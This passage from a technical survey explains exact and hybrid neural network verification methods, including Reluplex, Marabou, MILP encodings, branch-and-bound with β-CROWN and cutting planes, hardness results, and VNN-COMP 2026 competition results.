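When a case leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which split caused it. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once instead of trying their alternatives. SAT and SMT solvers have long used this technique, called *conflict analysis*.

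### Early results on ACAS Xu

The table gives some of the 2017 results. Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers.

| Property | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| The score for doing nothing stays below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | proved on 41 networks, unresolved on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| The network never advises doing nothing when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two versions) | both proved on 42 networks | 11 hours for the 84 proofs |
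| The network advises a strong right turn when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | proved on 1 network | 5.4 hours |
| The network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large | unresolved on 1 network | timed out |
| With a large vertical separation, after advising a weak left turn, the network advises the same again or nothing | refuted on 1 network | 11 hours |

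The proofs in the first row took an average of 2 hours 40 minutes each and about 1.5 million splits in total. The deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47, far below the 300 ReLUs in each network, so the solver never had to split on most of them.

The size of the region had a large effect on solving time. For one input, Reluplex proved local robustness in 6 seconds at ε = 0.01, 221 seconds at ε = 0.025 and about four hours at ε = 0.1. A larger region leaves more neurons unstable and gives the solver a larger space to search.

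These times were a large advance in 2017, since earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. They are now mainly of historical interest, and *Reluplex* has had successors, including *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for convolutional networks.

### Marabou

The main successor to Reluplex is Marabou, which began as a new implementation of it. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver that still searches for a violation and splits when necessary, but most of the steps between splits have been replaced.

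Marabou's default procedure, DeepSoI, handles all the mismatched neurons together. It starts from a relaxation in which each output a may exceed its correct value, ReLU(z), and adds up the excess over all neurons. It then searches for values that bring the total to zero. Such values describe a real run of the network. In the small network with y ≥ 2.5, the total can't fall below 0.5, because the two correct outputs add up to at most 2. The search is partly random and can't prove by itself that zero is unreachable. If it gets stuck, Marabou splits on the neuron it estimates has the largest effect on the total.

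Marabou also relies on the abstract domains from the previous section. By default, it runs a DeepPoly/CROWN analysis with the latest bounds each time it reaches a new case, and passes the tighter bounds straight back to the search. Marabou's parallel mode can divide the input region among several workers when the network has ten inputs or fewer. With more inputs, it divides the problem by splitting on neurons.

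Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version of the solver on 745 instances, with a one-hour limit on each. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 instances and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB, partly because a split now changes only the bounds on existing variables, so the solver doesn't have to save and restore its whole table of equations.

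### One binary variable per unstable neuron

A MILP solver needs the choice between active and inactive in the form of a number. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable neuron a binary variable s, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. If z lies between l and u, four inequalities define the ReLU exactly:

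- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u·s
- a ≤ z − l(1 − s)

With s = 0, the third inequality becomes a ≤ 0, so a = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. With s = 1, the fourth becomes a ≤ z, so a = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. Active and inactive neurons need no binary variable.

In the small network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons. The solver maximises a₁ + a₂ subject to:

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1
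- a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ z₁, a₁ ≤ 2s₁ and a₁ ≤ z₁ + 2(1 − s₁)
- a₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ z₂, a₂ ≤ 2s₂ and a₂ ≤ z₂ + 2(1 − s₂)
- s₁ and s₂ are each 0 or 1

The solver first lets s₁ and s₂ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The two upper limits on a₁ are least restrictive where they meet, at s₁ = (z₁ + 2)/4. This gives a₁ ≤ ½z₁ + 1, the upper edge of the triangle from the previous section. The same holds for any unstable neuron, so the first linear program is the triangle relaxation. Its maximum here is again 3, with s₁ = s₂ = ¾.

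A value of ¾ means that the solver has not decided whether either neuron is active. It picks one of the binaries and tries both values:

| Binaries fixed | Upper bound on y | Where the linear program reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | (1, 0), with s₁ = s₂ = ¾ |
| s₁ = 0 | 2 | (1, −1), with s₂ = 1 |
| s₁ = 1 | 3 | (1, 1), with s₂ = ½ |
| s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| s₁ = 1, s₂ = 1 | 2 | any point with x₁ = 1 |

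The case s₁ = 0 needs no further split. Its linear program returned a whole number for s₂, so the solution is a real run of the network, with y = 2. The case s₁ = 1 still has an upper bound of 3 on y, so the solver has to fix s₂ as well. The remaining cases then have a bound of 2, which is the exact maximum.

How much of this work a property needs depends on its margin. The first linear program proves y ≤ 3.5, but proving y ≤ 2.5 takes all five. Running the network on the first program's input, (1, 0), gives y = 2, which refutes y ≤ 1.5.

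### Why the encoding needs good bounds

The inequalities contain l and u, so these bounds must be computed before the MILP solver can start, usually with an abstract domain or a series of linear programs. The bounds must be sound, because if they exclude values that z can take, the encoding may exclude a genuine counterexample.

Loose bounds weaken every linear program the solver runs, though they don't change the final answer. If the only known bounds on z₁ and z₂ were −10 and 10, the upper edge for each neuron would be ½z + 5, and the first program would return 11 instead of 3. Loose bounds also make more neurons count as unstable, which adds binary variables.

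MIPVerify, the verifier from Tjeng and colleagues, first computes interval bounds for each neuron. It solves linear programs to tighten these bounds only if they don't show whether the neuron is active or inactive. In the first layer it uses only intervals, which are exact there because the inputs vary independently. It also drops any label whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another label.

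Tjeng and colleagues measured how much these steps helped by removing them one at a time. The task was to check robustness at ε = 0.1 for an MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs.

| Version | Mean time per image | Timed out |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.5 s | 0% |
| Linear programs from the start, without intervals first | 7.8 s | 0% |
| Bounds that hold for all possible images, not just those within ε | 58 s | 0.47% |
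| Symmetric bounds, from −M to M | 4,598 s | 3% |

The last version replaces l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, as several earlier MILP verifiers did. For a neuron whose input is between −10 and 1, the range becomes −10 to 10. At z = 1, where the correct output is 1, the relaxation allows outputs up to 5.5. The change made verification about 1,300 times slower. Computing bounds took 97% of the time, probably because those linear programs contain the loosened inequalities from earlier layers. With the full method, at least half the images needed no search.

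The number of unstable neurons affected the running time more than network size did. The classifier in the table was trained against a relaxation and had an average of 121 unstable neurons per image. A network with the same architecture, but trained on attacked images, had 546 and took 136 seconds per image. A network ten times the size, also trained against a relaxation, had 312 and took 46 seconds.

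These results also help explain an earlier one. When Katz and colleagues tried the MILP solver Gurobi on their eight ACAS Xu queries, it solved three within a second each and timed out on the other five. They noted that it was fast whenever it didn't have to split into cases. Tjeng and colleagues, who used much tighter bounds on different networks, found their method two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex on MNIST.

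They also verified a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 107,496 ReLUs, reaching their 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images. But the network had been trained against a relaxation, and it misclassified 73% of the unmodified test images. Those images were already counterexamples, so most of the test set needed no proof of robustness.

### How hard the problem is in theory

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that running the network is a quick way to check a proposed counterexample, and that a fast method for deciding every instance would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

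The proof starts from one of those problems, 3-SAT, which asks whether a formula can be satisfied. The formula is a list of clauses, each with three literals, which are true-or-false variables or their negations. An assignment satisfies it by making at least one literal true in every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can check a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ by computing 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 if any literal is true and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up these results can output the number of clauses only if the formula can be satisfied.

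The difficulty is that network inputs can also be fractions, and three literals at ⅓ would pass the check. The 2017 paper adds a constraint meant to keep every input near 0 or 1, but as printed it also accepts 0.5. The theorem is still correct, and Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a construction that avoids the problem. For each clause, the network computes:

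⅔[ReLU(q₁ − ½) + ReLU(q₂ − ½) + ReLU(q₃ − ½)] − ReLU((q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3 − ⅓)

A clause with one, two or three true literals contributes ⅓, and a clause with none contributes 0. Rounding fractional inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the total. A formula with m clauses is therefore satisfiable if and only if the network's maximum is m/3. The network has only one hidden layer, so verification is hard even for shallow networks.

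NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and Soltanalian shows that hard instances don't all depend on unusually precise weights. Even after random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 is added to every weight, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. An adversary still chooses the starting networks, so the theorem doesn't show that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

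Other research has sought the minimum time that exact verification requires. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) consider the simplest exact method, which lists every linear piece of the network. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons has on the order of n^(hd) pieces. For an ACAS Xu network, with 50 neurons in each hidden layer, that is around 10^51, far fewer than the 2^300 (about 10^90) combinations of active and inactive neurons but still far too many to list. Froese and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better in general, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables.

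The ETH is false. OpenAI announced a refutation in October 2026, and Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered it in "The Exponential Time Refutation", a post in *Computational Complexity*. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of the new 3-SAT algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n) for n variables. The refutation removes the support for the claim that listing the pieces is essentially optimal, and for the related ETH-based lower bounds that Froese and colleagues give for zonotope containment and Lipschitz constants. A faster verifier may exist, but the refutation doesn't provide one.

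Neither NP-completeness nor Soltanalian's theorem depends on the ETH. The new algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so it leaves open whether all NP problems can be solved in polynomial time. Froese and colleagues also prove W-hardness, a separate kind of hardness, which suggests that verification remains difficult even when the number of inputs is small. The usual interpretation of W-hardness relies on a weaker assumption than the ETH, and refuting the ETH does not settle that assumption.

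### What solvers offer besides precision

When a solver refutes a property, it returns an input that people can examine. The last counterexample in the ACAS Xu table revealed a case where the network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace. Signs of the discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

A MILP solver can also find exact optima, such as the smallest change to an image that alters its label. Exact answers for every image in a test set give the share of images that have counterexamples as a single number instead of a range. For the MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, an attack had found counterexamples for 4.11% of the images, and the best earlier proof put the share at no more than 5.82%. Tjeng and colleagues showed that it was exactly 4.38%.

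Solvers can check properties that involve several runs of a network or several networks. Researchers looked for infinite loops in a robot's behaviour by giving Marabou several copies of the control network, linked by constraints on how the robot moves, and requiring the final state to equal the first. Marabou found loops that gradient-based searches had missed, and some of these loops also occurred on the real robot. Other users have joined an image classifier to a second network that generates changes in the weather, then checked whether the label stays the same. But each copy adds neurons, and when Katz and colleagues used two copies to check robustness over all inputs at once, they succeeded only on small networks.

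These methods are exact only for functions made of linear pieces. These include ReLU, leaky ReLU, absolute value, sign, rounding, clipping and maximum. Convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections in residual networks are linear and cause no difficulty. For the maximum of several values, the MILP encoding uses one binary variable per value and requires exactly one of these variables to be 1.

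Sigmoid and tanh are smooth curves that no finite number of linear pieces can match exactly. Marabou's exact search doesn't support sigmoid, tanh, softmax or the product of two variables, and its MILP encoding replaces all four with relaxations. Marabou has a separate mode for sigmoid and tanh that refines the approximation step by step. A verifier can usually leave out a softmax at the end of a classifier because it doesn't change which label has the highest score, but it can't leave out the softmax inside a language model's attention layers.

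## Combining cheap bounds with exact search

The MILP solver in the previous section used branch-and-bound, starting with a relaxation and splitting into cases only when the relaxation was too loose. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that SMT solvers such as Reluplex follow the same pattern. Branch-and-bound lets a designer choose how to bound a case separately from how to split it, so a verifier can use a fast abstract domain on most cases and a more exact method on the rest.

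### Bound, split, repeat

To check a property y ≤ c, the verifier keeps a list of undecided cases, which at first contains only the whole region. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a case from the list.
2. Compute an upper bound on y for that case, and run the network on one or more inputs from it.
3. If any of those inputs gives y above c, stop, because the property is false.
4. If the upper bound is at or below c, close the case.
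5. Otherwise, split the case in two and put both parts on the list.

If the list is empty, the property is proved. Reluplex computes bounds with simplex, using a relaxation that is looser than the triangle because it caps each ReLU's output at u instead of at the triangle's sloping edge. On the small network, its first bound is 4, compared with 3 for the triangle.

The table shows the search for y ≤ 2.5, with linear bounds in place of the MILP solver's linear programs.

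| Case | Linear bound on y | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole square | x₁ + 2 | 3 | split on z₁ |
| z₁ < 0 | ½x₁ − ½x₂ + 1 | 2 | closed |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | 1½x₁ + ½x₂ + 1 | 3 | split on z₂ |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ < 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | closed |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 | closed |

The first split closes one case but leaves the overall bound at 3. Before the split, the bound peaks at (1, 0), where the relaxation overstates each ReLU by ½. Once z₁ is exact, the peak moves to (1, 1), where z₂ = 0 and the relaxation overstates the second ReLU by 1, so the total error is unchanged. Only the next split removes this error. A split can therefore be necessary even if it brings no immediate gain, which makes it hard to choose splits by how much they improve the bound.

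*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) nevertheless got good results from a fast estimate of that improvement. Its rule, BaBSR, scores every unstable neuron in a single backward pass. For a neuron with no constant term, the score is the neuron's weight in the bound times −ul/(u − l), the height of the triangle's upper edge at z = 0. Both neurons in the small network score 1. A later rule, filtered smart branching (FSB), takes the few best candidates from BaBSR, computes bounds for the resulting cases and keeps the split that improves the bound most.

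BaBSR's estimate assumes that splitting one neuron leaves the others unchanged. On synthetic networks with highly correlated neurons, where that assumption fails, BaBSR was among the worst methods that Bunel and colleagues tested, and a plain MILP solver was the best.

Branch-and-bound also works for sigmoid, tanh and other smooth functions that exact solvers cannot encode, provided the verifier has sound bounds for them. Each split lets the bounds enclose the curves more tightly. α,β-CROWN does this with a method called GenBaB.

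### Splitting neurons or inputs

A verifier can instead divide the input region. Cutting the square at x₁ = 0 changes the bounds on z₁ and z₂ in both halves, and the upper bound on y becomes 1.33 on the left and 2.67 on the right. Cutting the right half again at x₁ = 0.5 gives 1.8 and 2.4, which proves y ≤ 2.5 after five bound computations, the same number as before. Cutting on x₂ instead takes seven, because the first cut leaves both halves at 2.67 and each must be cut again.

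The two kinds of split differ more when the margin is small. Splitting both neurons gives the exact maximum, so the same five bounds also prove y ≤ 2.01, and even y ≤ 2. Input splitting along x₁ takes 17 bounds to prove y ≤ 2.01, and it can never prove y ≤ 2. The second neuron remains unstable in the box around the corner (1, 1) however small that box becomes, and the bound there stays slightly above 2.

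Splitting the input region into smaller boxes tightens the bounds in every layer. Every box also contains real inputs, whereas no input satisfies some combinations of neuron splits. But the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A neuron usually depends on many inputs, so splitting on it constrains all of them at once.

*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* compares the two within one tool, using constrained zonotopes for both. The table shows how many properties PyRAT proved or refuted within time limits of 60 to 116 seconds.

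| Benchmark | Inputs | Properties | Settled by splitting inputs | Settled by splitting neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN (controllers) | 4 | 60 | 60 | 19 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 185 | 125 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifier | 3,072 | 100 | 20 | 44 |

On the image classifier, input splitting settled nothing beyond what PyRAT had settled without splits. The number of inputs clearly matters, but the results in the neuron column also depend on PyRAT's rule for choosing which neurons to split, which its developers consider a weak point. CORA, another competition entrant, splits inputs and neurons at the same time.

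### Split constraints inside bound propagation

Splitting on z₁ creates two cases, z₁ ≥ 0 and z₁ < 0. A linear programming solver can add the condition for each case to its constraints. CROWN can only use the condition to replace the split ReLU with z₁ or 0. It still takes the final maximum or minimum over the whole input box, including inputs that break the condition.

The output y equals 2x₁ when z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0. These conditions imply x₁ ≥ 0, so y is at least 0, but CROWN minimises 2x₁ over the whole square and returns −2.

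β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Beta-CROWN*, corrects this with one extra number β ≥ 0 for each split. In this case β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ can't be negative, so subtracting it from y gives a valid lower bound:

y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂)

Setting both β values to 0 gives CROWN's bound of −2, while setting both to 1 cancels every term and gives the exact answer, 0. In a deep network, the verifier adds these terms layer by layer during the backward pass and improves the β values and the slopes α together by gradient steps. It can stop at any time because every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound.

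The verifier can use the same numbers to detect impossible cases. Suppose two neurons have inputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1, and a case makes the first inactive and the second active. To compute an upper bound, the verifier may add β times the second input and subtract β times the first. These terms sum to −β, so the bound falls without limit as β grows, which means that no input satisfies the case. Plain CROWN can't detect this, so branch-and-bound with CROWN alone is not complete. Wang and colleagues proved that branch-and-bound becomes complete when it uses β-CROWN.

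The β-CROWN paper also proves that, for fixed bounds on the neurons' inputs, the best α and β give the same answer as a linear program that includes the split conditions. β-CROWN can do better than this linear program by tightening those input bounds during the optimisation. With β fixed, a pass takes about as much computation as one pass of CROWN.

### Cutting planes

Besides splitting, a verifier can improve a relaxation by adding a *cutting plane*, or cut, which is an inequality that every real run of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate. The inequalities a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ from the section on abstract domains are cuts for the small network. The relaxation's best point, with a₁ = a₂ = 1.5 at the input (1, 0), violates both. With these cuts, the verifier can prove y ≤ 2.5 without splitting.

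MILP solvers automatically generate inequalities called cuts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, found that a MILP solver could quickly solve some instances on which the best specialised verifiers timed out, sometimes without branching at all. They attributed this to the solver's cuts. These can involve neurons from different layers as well as the binary variables that mark each neuron as active or inactive, and β-CROWN could not use them.

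Their method, GCP-CROWN, extends the idea behind β-CROWN by giving each cut its own multiplier. With both multipliers at 1, the two cuts above turn the upper bound into:

y ≤ a₁ + a₂ + (1 + x₂ − a₁) + (1 − x₂ − a₂) = 2

GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from a MILP solver that runs on the CPU, with its own branching turned off, while the GPU runs branch-and-bound. Neither process waits for the other. The GPU process checks for new cuts at each round and works as ordinary β-CROWN until some arrive. The solver derives the cuts for the whole input region, so they remain valid in every case that branching creates. Unlike most verifiers, GCP-CROWN starts with the easiest cases when there are too many for one GPU batch, so that the harder ones benefit from cuts that arrive later.

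BICCOS, another method in α,β-CROWN, takes its cuts from the search. Once the verifier has closed a case, no counterexample can have that combination of active and inactive neurons, so an inequality on the binary variables can exclude the combination from the rest of the search. In the small network, closing the case z₁ < 0 gives the cut s₁ ≥ 1. Unlike an ordinary cut, this one excludes real runs of the network, but none of them is a counterexample. BICCOS also tries to drop splits that the proof did not need, because a cut with fewer neurons excludes more cases.

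### Many cheap bounds or a few expensive ones

The more time a verifier spends on each case, the fewer cases it can examine within a time limit. On a single CPU core, Bunel and colleagues found that spending more time on careful bounds worked better for small networks. Their best method for ACAS Xu recomputed the bounds on every neuron with linear programs, which took about 1.8 seconds per case, compared with 0.3 seconds for Reluplex. It settled 98% of the properties within an hour, while Reluplex settled 79% within two hours. Reluplex used a slower linear programming solver, which may explain part of the gap.

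The same approach failed on larger networks. On an MNIST classifier with 1,226 ReLUs, a method that recomputed every bound in this way after each neuron split solved none of the easy properties within 100 seconds. BaBSR, which used rough bounds on the neurons and solved one linear program per case, did best on these properties.

GPUs give fast bounds a further advantage. Bound propagation consists mainly of matrix multiplications with the same weights in every case, so a GPU can process many cases in one batch. Linear programming solvers are hard to run in parallel this way. The table gives results for a CIFAR-10 network on 100 properties, with a one-hour limit for each. Wang et al. and Zhang et al. both took the BaBSR results from earlier work, which used different hardware.

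| Method | How it bounds a case | Mean number of branches | Mean time | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | linear program | 1,020 | 2,368 s | 36% |
| β-CROWN, splitting by BaBSR's rule | bound propagation on a GPU | 510,000 | 226 s | 6% |
| β-CROWN, splitting by FSB | bound propagation on a GPU | 208,000 | 118 s | 3% |
| MILP solver with α-CROWN's neuron bounds | linear program with cuts | 8,520 | 336 s | 3% |
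| GCP-CROWN, splitting by FSB | bound propagation on a GPU, with cuts | 2,580 | 4 s | 0% |

With the same splitting rule, β-CROWN processed about 5,000 times as many branches per second as the search based on linear programs, which far outweighed the extra branches it explored. A better splitting rule then more than halved the number of branches, and cuts reduced it another 80-fold. Bounds that take little compute therefore work best when other techniques reduce the number of branches.

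Cuts helped less on seven networks from another benchmark, most of them trained on adversarial examples. GCP-CROWN verified 1.5 to 6 percentage points more of the images than β-CROWN did. On the network with the most room for improvement, a CIFAR-10 classifier, certified accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.5%, compared with an upper bound of 65% from attacks. The MILP solver alone reached 27% on that network.

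### Calling a solver for part of the problem

Several verifiers use fast bounds by default and switch to an exact method only for selected neurons or cases. They differ mainly in their rule for switching.

**RefineZono**, a 2019 verifier from the group that developed DeepZ, bounds selected neurons in the first layers with MILP, uses linear programs in the next few layers, and relies on zonotopes alone for the rest. Exact work is best done in early layers because the MILP problems there are small and the tighter bounds benefit every later layer. Suppose a neuron in the next layer of the small network takes y − 2.5 as its input. The zonotope and a linear program both give an upper bound of 0.5, which leaves the neuron unstable. MILP shows that the input never exceeds −0.5, so the neuron is always inactive.

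RefineZono's developers reported significantly better precision than the leading verifiers of the time, on both fully connected and convolutional networks. Bunel and colleagues later got mixed results with its successor, RefinePoly, which feeds refined bounds into a final MILP problem. They limited each refinement to ten seconds. On an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, RefinePoly outperformed a MILP solver whose bounds took less computation, but it did worse than that solver on the smaller version with 1,226.

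Wang and colleagues adopted the approach for small fully connected networks. They used 80% of the time budget to compute MILP bounds for individual neurons before β-CROWN began to split. On an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, they proved 69.9% of images robust, compared with 51.0% for PRIMA and 16.0% for DeepPoly. They found the MILP bounds helpful, but the splitting also contributed to the 69.9% figure.

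**nnenum** carries star sets through the network. At an undecided neuron, it first tries to prove the property by over-approximating the rest of the network, starting with a coarse abstraction and moving to finer ones if necessary. If none succeeds, it splits the star exactly at that neuron and tries again on each half. The finer abstractions don't always help. On the small network, zonotopes and triangles both give 3 at the start, so the time spent on triangles is wasted.

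**NeuralSAT** organises the search like an SMT solver, but uses an abstraction instead of simplex to check whether a case can contain a counterexample. If the abstraction can't rule the case out, NeuralSAT splits on another neuron. If it can, NeuralSAT uses conflict analysis to find the splits responsible and records a *clause*, a logical rule that forbids that combination. In the search for y > 2.5, making z₁ inactive limits y to 2, so the clause is "z₁ is active". In a larger network, the solver might reach this contradiction after splitting on 20 other neurons, and the clause saves it from repeating the work for other combinations of those 20. A BICCOS cut is an inequality that expresses the same information.

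*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes an **exactness gate**, which switches neurons from relaxed to exact encodings in steps. When the relaxation is inconclusive, the verifier takes a point that the relaxation allows but that breaks the property, and runs the network on that point's input. If the real output also breaks the property, the input is a counterexample. Otherwise, some relaxed ReLU outputs at that point must be wrong, so the verifier makes at least one of those neurons exact and solves again.

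For the property y ≤ 2.5, the solver might first return the point (1, 0), where the relaxation has a₁ = a₂ = 1.5 and the correct value of both is 1. If the verifier makes the first neuron exact, the solver can still return (1, 1) with a₂ = 1 instead of 0. Making the second neuron exact also leaves no solution, which proves the property. In a larger network, many neurons might never need exact treatment, because a proof with some neurons relaxed is still sound. The process needs at most one round per unstable neuron, though each round may be slow. If the gate runs out of its budget, the verifier splits the case instead.

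Gokavarapu gives proofs and pseudocode but no implementation or experiments. The relaxation settles the paper's worked example before the gate is needed, so there is no evidence yet that the rule saves time.

According to Ladner and colleagues, **Bright** runs branch-and-bound on a GPU and lets researchers decide when to pass individual cases to a MILP solver by adding their own procedures.

Results from PyRAT suggest one such condition. On a network with 75 ReLUs, an exact MILP encoding proved four properties in 6 seconds, while branch-and-bound needed about 95. On ACAS Xu, whose networks have 300 ReLUs, the same encoding left 150 of 186 properties unresolved, while branch-and-bound on the inputs left one. Each neuron split removes at least one unstable neuron, so after enough splits the MILP solver may easily solve a case that was too hard for it at the start.

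## What published comparisons show about accuracy and speed

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce one of the tools they test. In the annual competition, VNN-COMP, the organisers run every tool under common rules. Sound verifiers should agree when they reach an answer, so they differ mainly in how many instances they solve within the time limit and how long they take.

### How the 2026 competition worked

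Each team chose one of three rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on a machine with 32 virtual processor cores and a 24 GB GPU. SuperSimple, nnenum and SobolBox ran on one with 64 cores and no GPU.

A *benchmark* is a set of related instances, such as one image classifier with 100 images to check. Its proposers set the time limits, which normally add up to no more than six hours. The regular track has 3,373 instances from the 24 benchmarks that at least half the participants voted for. The other 245 instances form an extended track.

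Any correct answer within the time limit earns the same points, regardless of speed. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. Cersyve, with 12 control problems, therefore counts as much as safeNLP, with 1,080 sentence-classification problems. Teams choose the settings for their own tools, and some, including the NNV team, adapt their procedure to each benchmark.

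α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that it also won the previous year, when the organisers ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks. PyRAT came third both times. NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth, although both reports list the same version of it.

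Vibecheck, a newcomer, took second place in 2026 with 2,279 points. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, a MILP solver and branch-and-bound on a GPU.

Participants also propose benchmarks, which could favor their own tools. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, but this doesn't explain the tool's win, because α,β-CROWN had the top score on all 17 of the others and dropped points only on its own team's benchmarks.

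### How much a search adds to cheap bounds

SuperSimple runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and it never splits a problem into cases. α,β-CROWN gets its linear bounds from the same software library and adds branch-and-bound, cutting planes and sometimes a MILP solver. Comparing the two shows roughly what these additions achieve, although α,β-CROWN also had a GPU. The totals come from Ladner and colleagues and cover the regular track.

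| | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 1,982 | 544 |
| Refuted | 1,182 | 1,007 |
| Settled in total | 3,164 (94%) | 1,551 (46%) |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. A simple attack is therefore enough to find most counterexamples, but most proofs need tighter bounds or a search.

The totals also depend heavily on one benchmark. safeNLP supplied 823 of the 1,551 instances that SuperSimple settled. Excluding safeNLP, SuperSimple settled 32% of the remaining instances and α,β-CROWN settled 91%.

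The next table gives the results for some of the benchmarks. Each pair of numbers is proofs and refutations.

| Benchmark | Task | Instances | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare | malware classification | 150 | 120 / 29 | 121 / 29 |
| CORA benchmark | image classification | 180 | 21 / 126 | 25 / 127 |
| Distribution shift | digits distorted by a second network | 72 | 53 / 8 | 64 / 8 |
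| safeNLP | sentence classification | 1,080 | 161 / 662 | 418 / 662 |
| ACAS Xu | collision avoidance | 186 | 54 / 38 | 139 / 47 |
| SAT ReLU | logic formulas written as networks | 100 | 31 / 34 | 50 / 50 |
| LinearizeNN | aircraft taxiing | 60 | 14 / 1 | 59 / 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | image classification | 200 | 0 / 33 | 127 / 33 |
| TinyImageNet | image classification | 200 | 0 / 35 | 139 / 38 |

On MalBeWare, linear bounds were enough for all but one of the proofs. SuperSimple settled 99.3% of the instances, more than Vibecheck or PyRAT. A user with similar networks would gain almost nothing from a more complex verifier.

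On safeNLP, the attack found every counterexample, but linear bounds gave fewer than two-fifths of the proofs. The networks have only 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances within the limit of 20 seconds per instance.

SuperSimple solved 49.5% of the ACAS Xu instances, while α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all of them within a 116-second limit. Many ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of distance and speed, so bounds on the whole region are loose. But the networks have only five inputs, so splitting the region works well. In 2017, Reluplex needed hours for some of these proofs.

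The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes 3-SAT formulas as networks, much like the NP-completeness proof in the section on exact solvers. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright settled all 100 instances. SuperSimple settled 65 but scored nothing because the organisers penalised 14 other answers. The formulas have at most 100 variables, so the perfect scores don't contradict the NP-completeness result, which concerns how solving time grows with problem size.

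Agate, another entrant, shows how far splitting the input region can make up for the coarse bounds of intervals, the only domain it uses. On ACAS Xu, Agate proved 85 properties and SuperSimple 54. On safeNLP, which has 30 inputs, Agate proved 162 and SuperSimple 161. On the CORA benchmark, which has at least 784 inputs, Agate proved none and SuperSimple 21. Agate also proved none on LinearizeNN, which has only four inputs but a much larger network than ACAS Xu, so having few inputs was not always enough.

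Branch-and-bound doesn't guarantee success either. On LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark about the stability of a controlled quadrotor drone, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 properties and refuted the other 12. No other tool proved any, including PyRAT, which also uses branch-and-bound. In 2025, α,β-CROWN's developers had added Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the bounds on the rest. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce the developers' statement that it reduces problem size and total running time by over 50% on similar stability problems.

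### Possible bias against cheap methods

SuperSimple scored zero on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet partly because of how the α,β-CROWN team built these benchmarks. To make them harder, the team removed the images that CROWN alone could prove robust, so SuperSimple's first proof method was bound to fail on almost every remaining image. The zeros show that α-CROWN didn't help either, but they don't measure how many ordinary test images fast bounds could verify.

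Other proposers also selected difficult instances:

- For a benchmark of vision transformers, the α,β-CROWN team removed both the images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify and those on which a strong attack succeeded.
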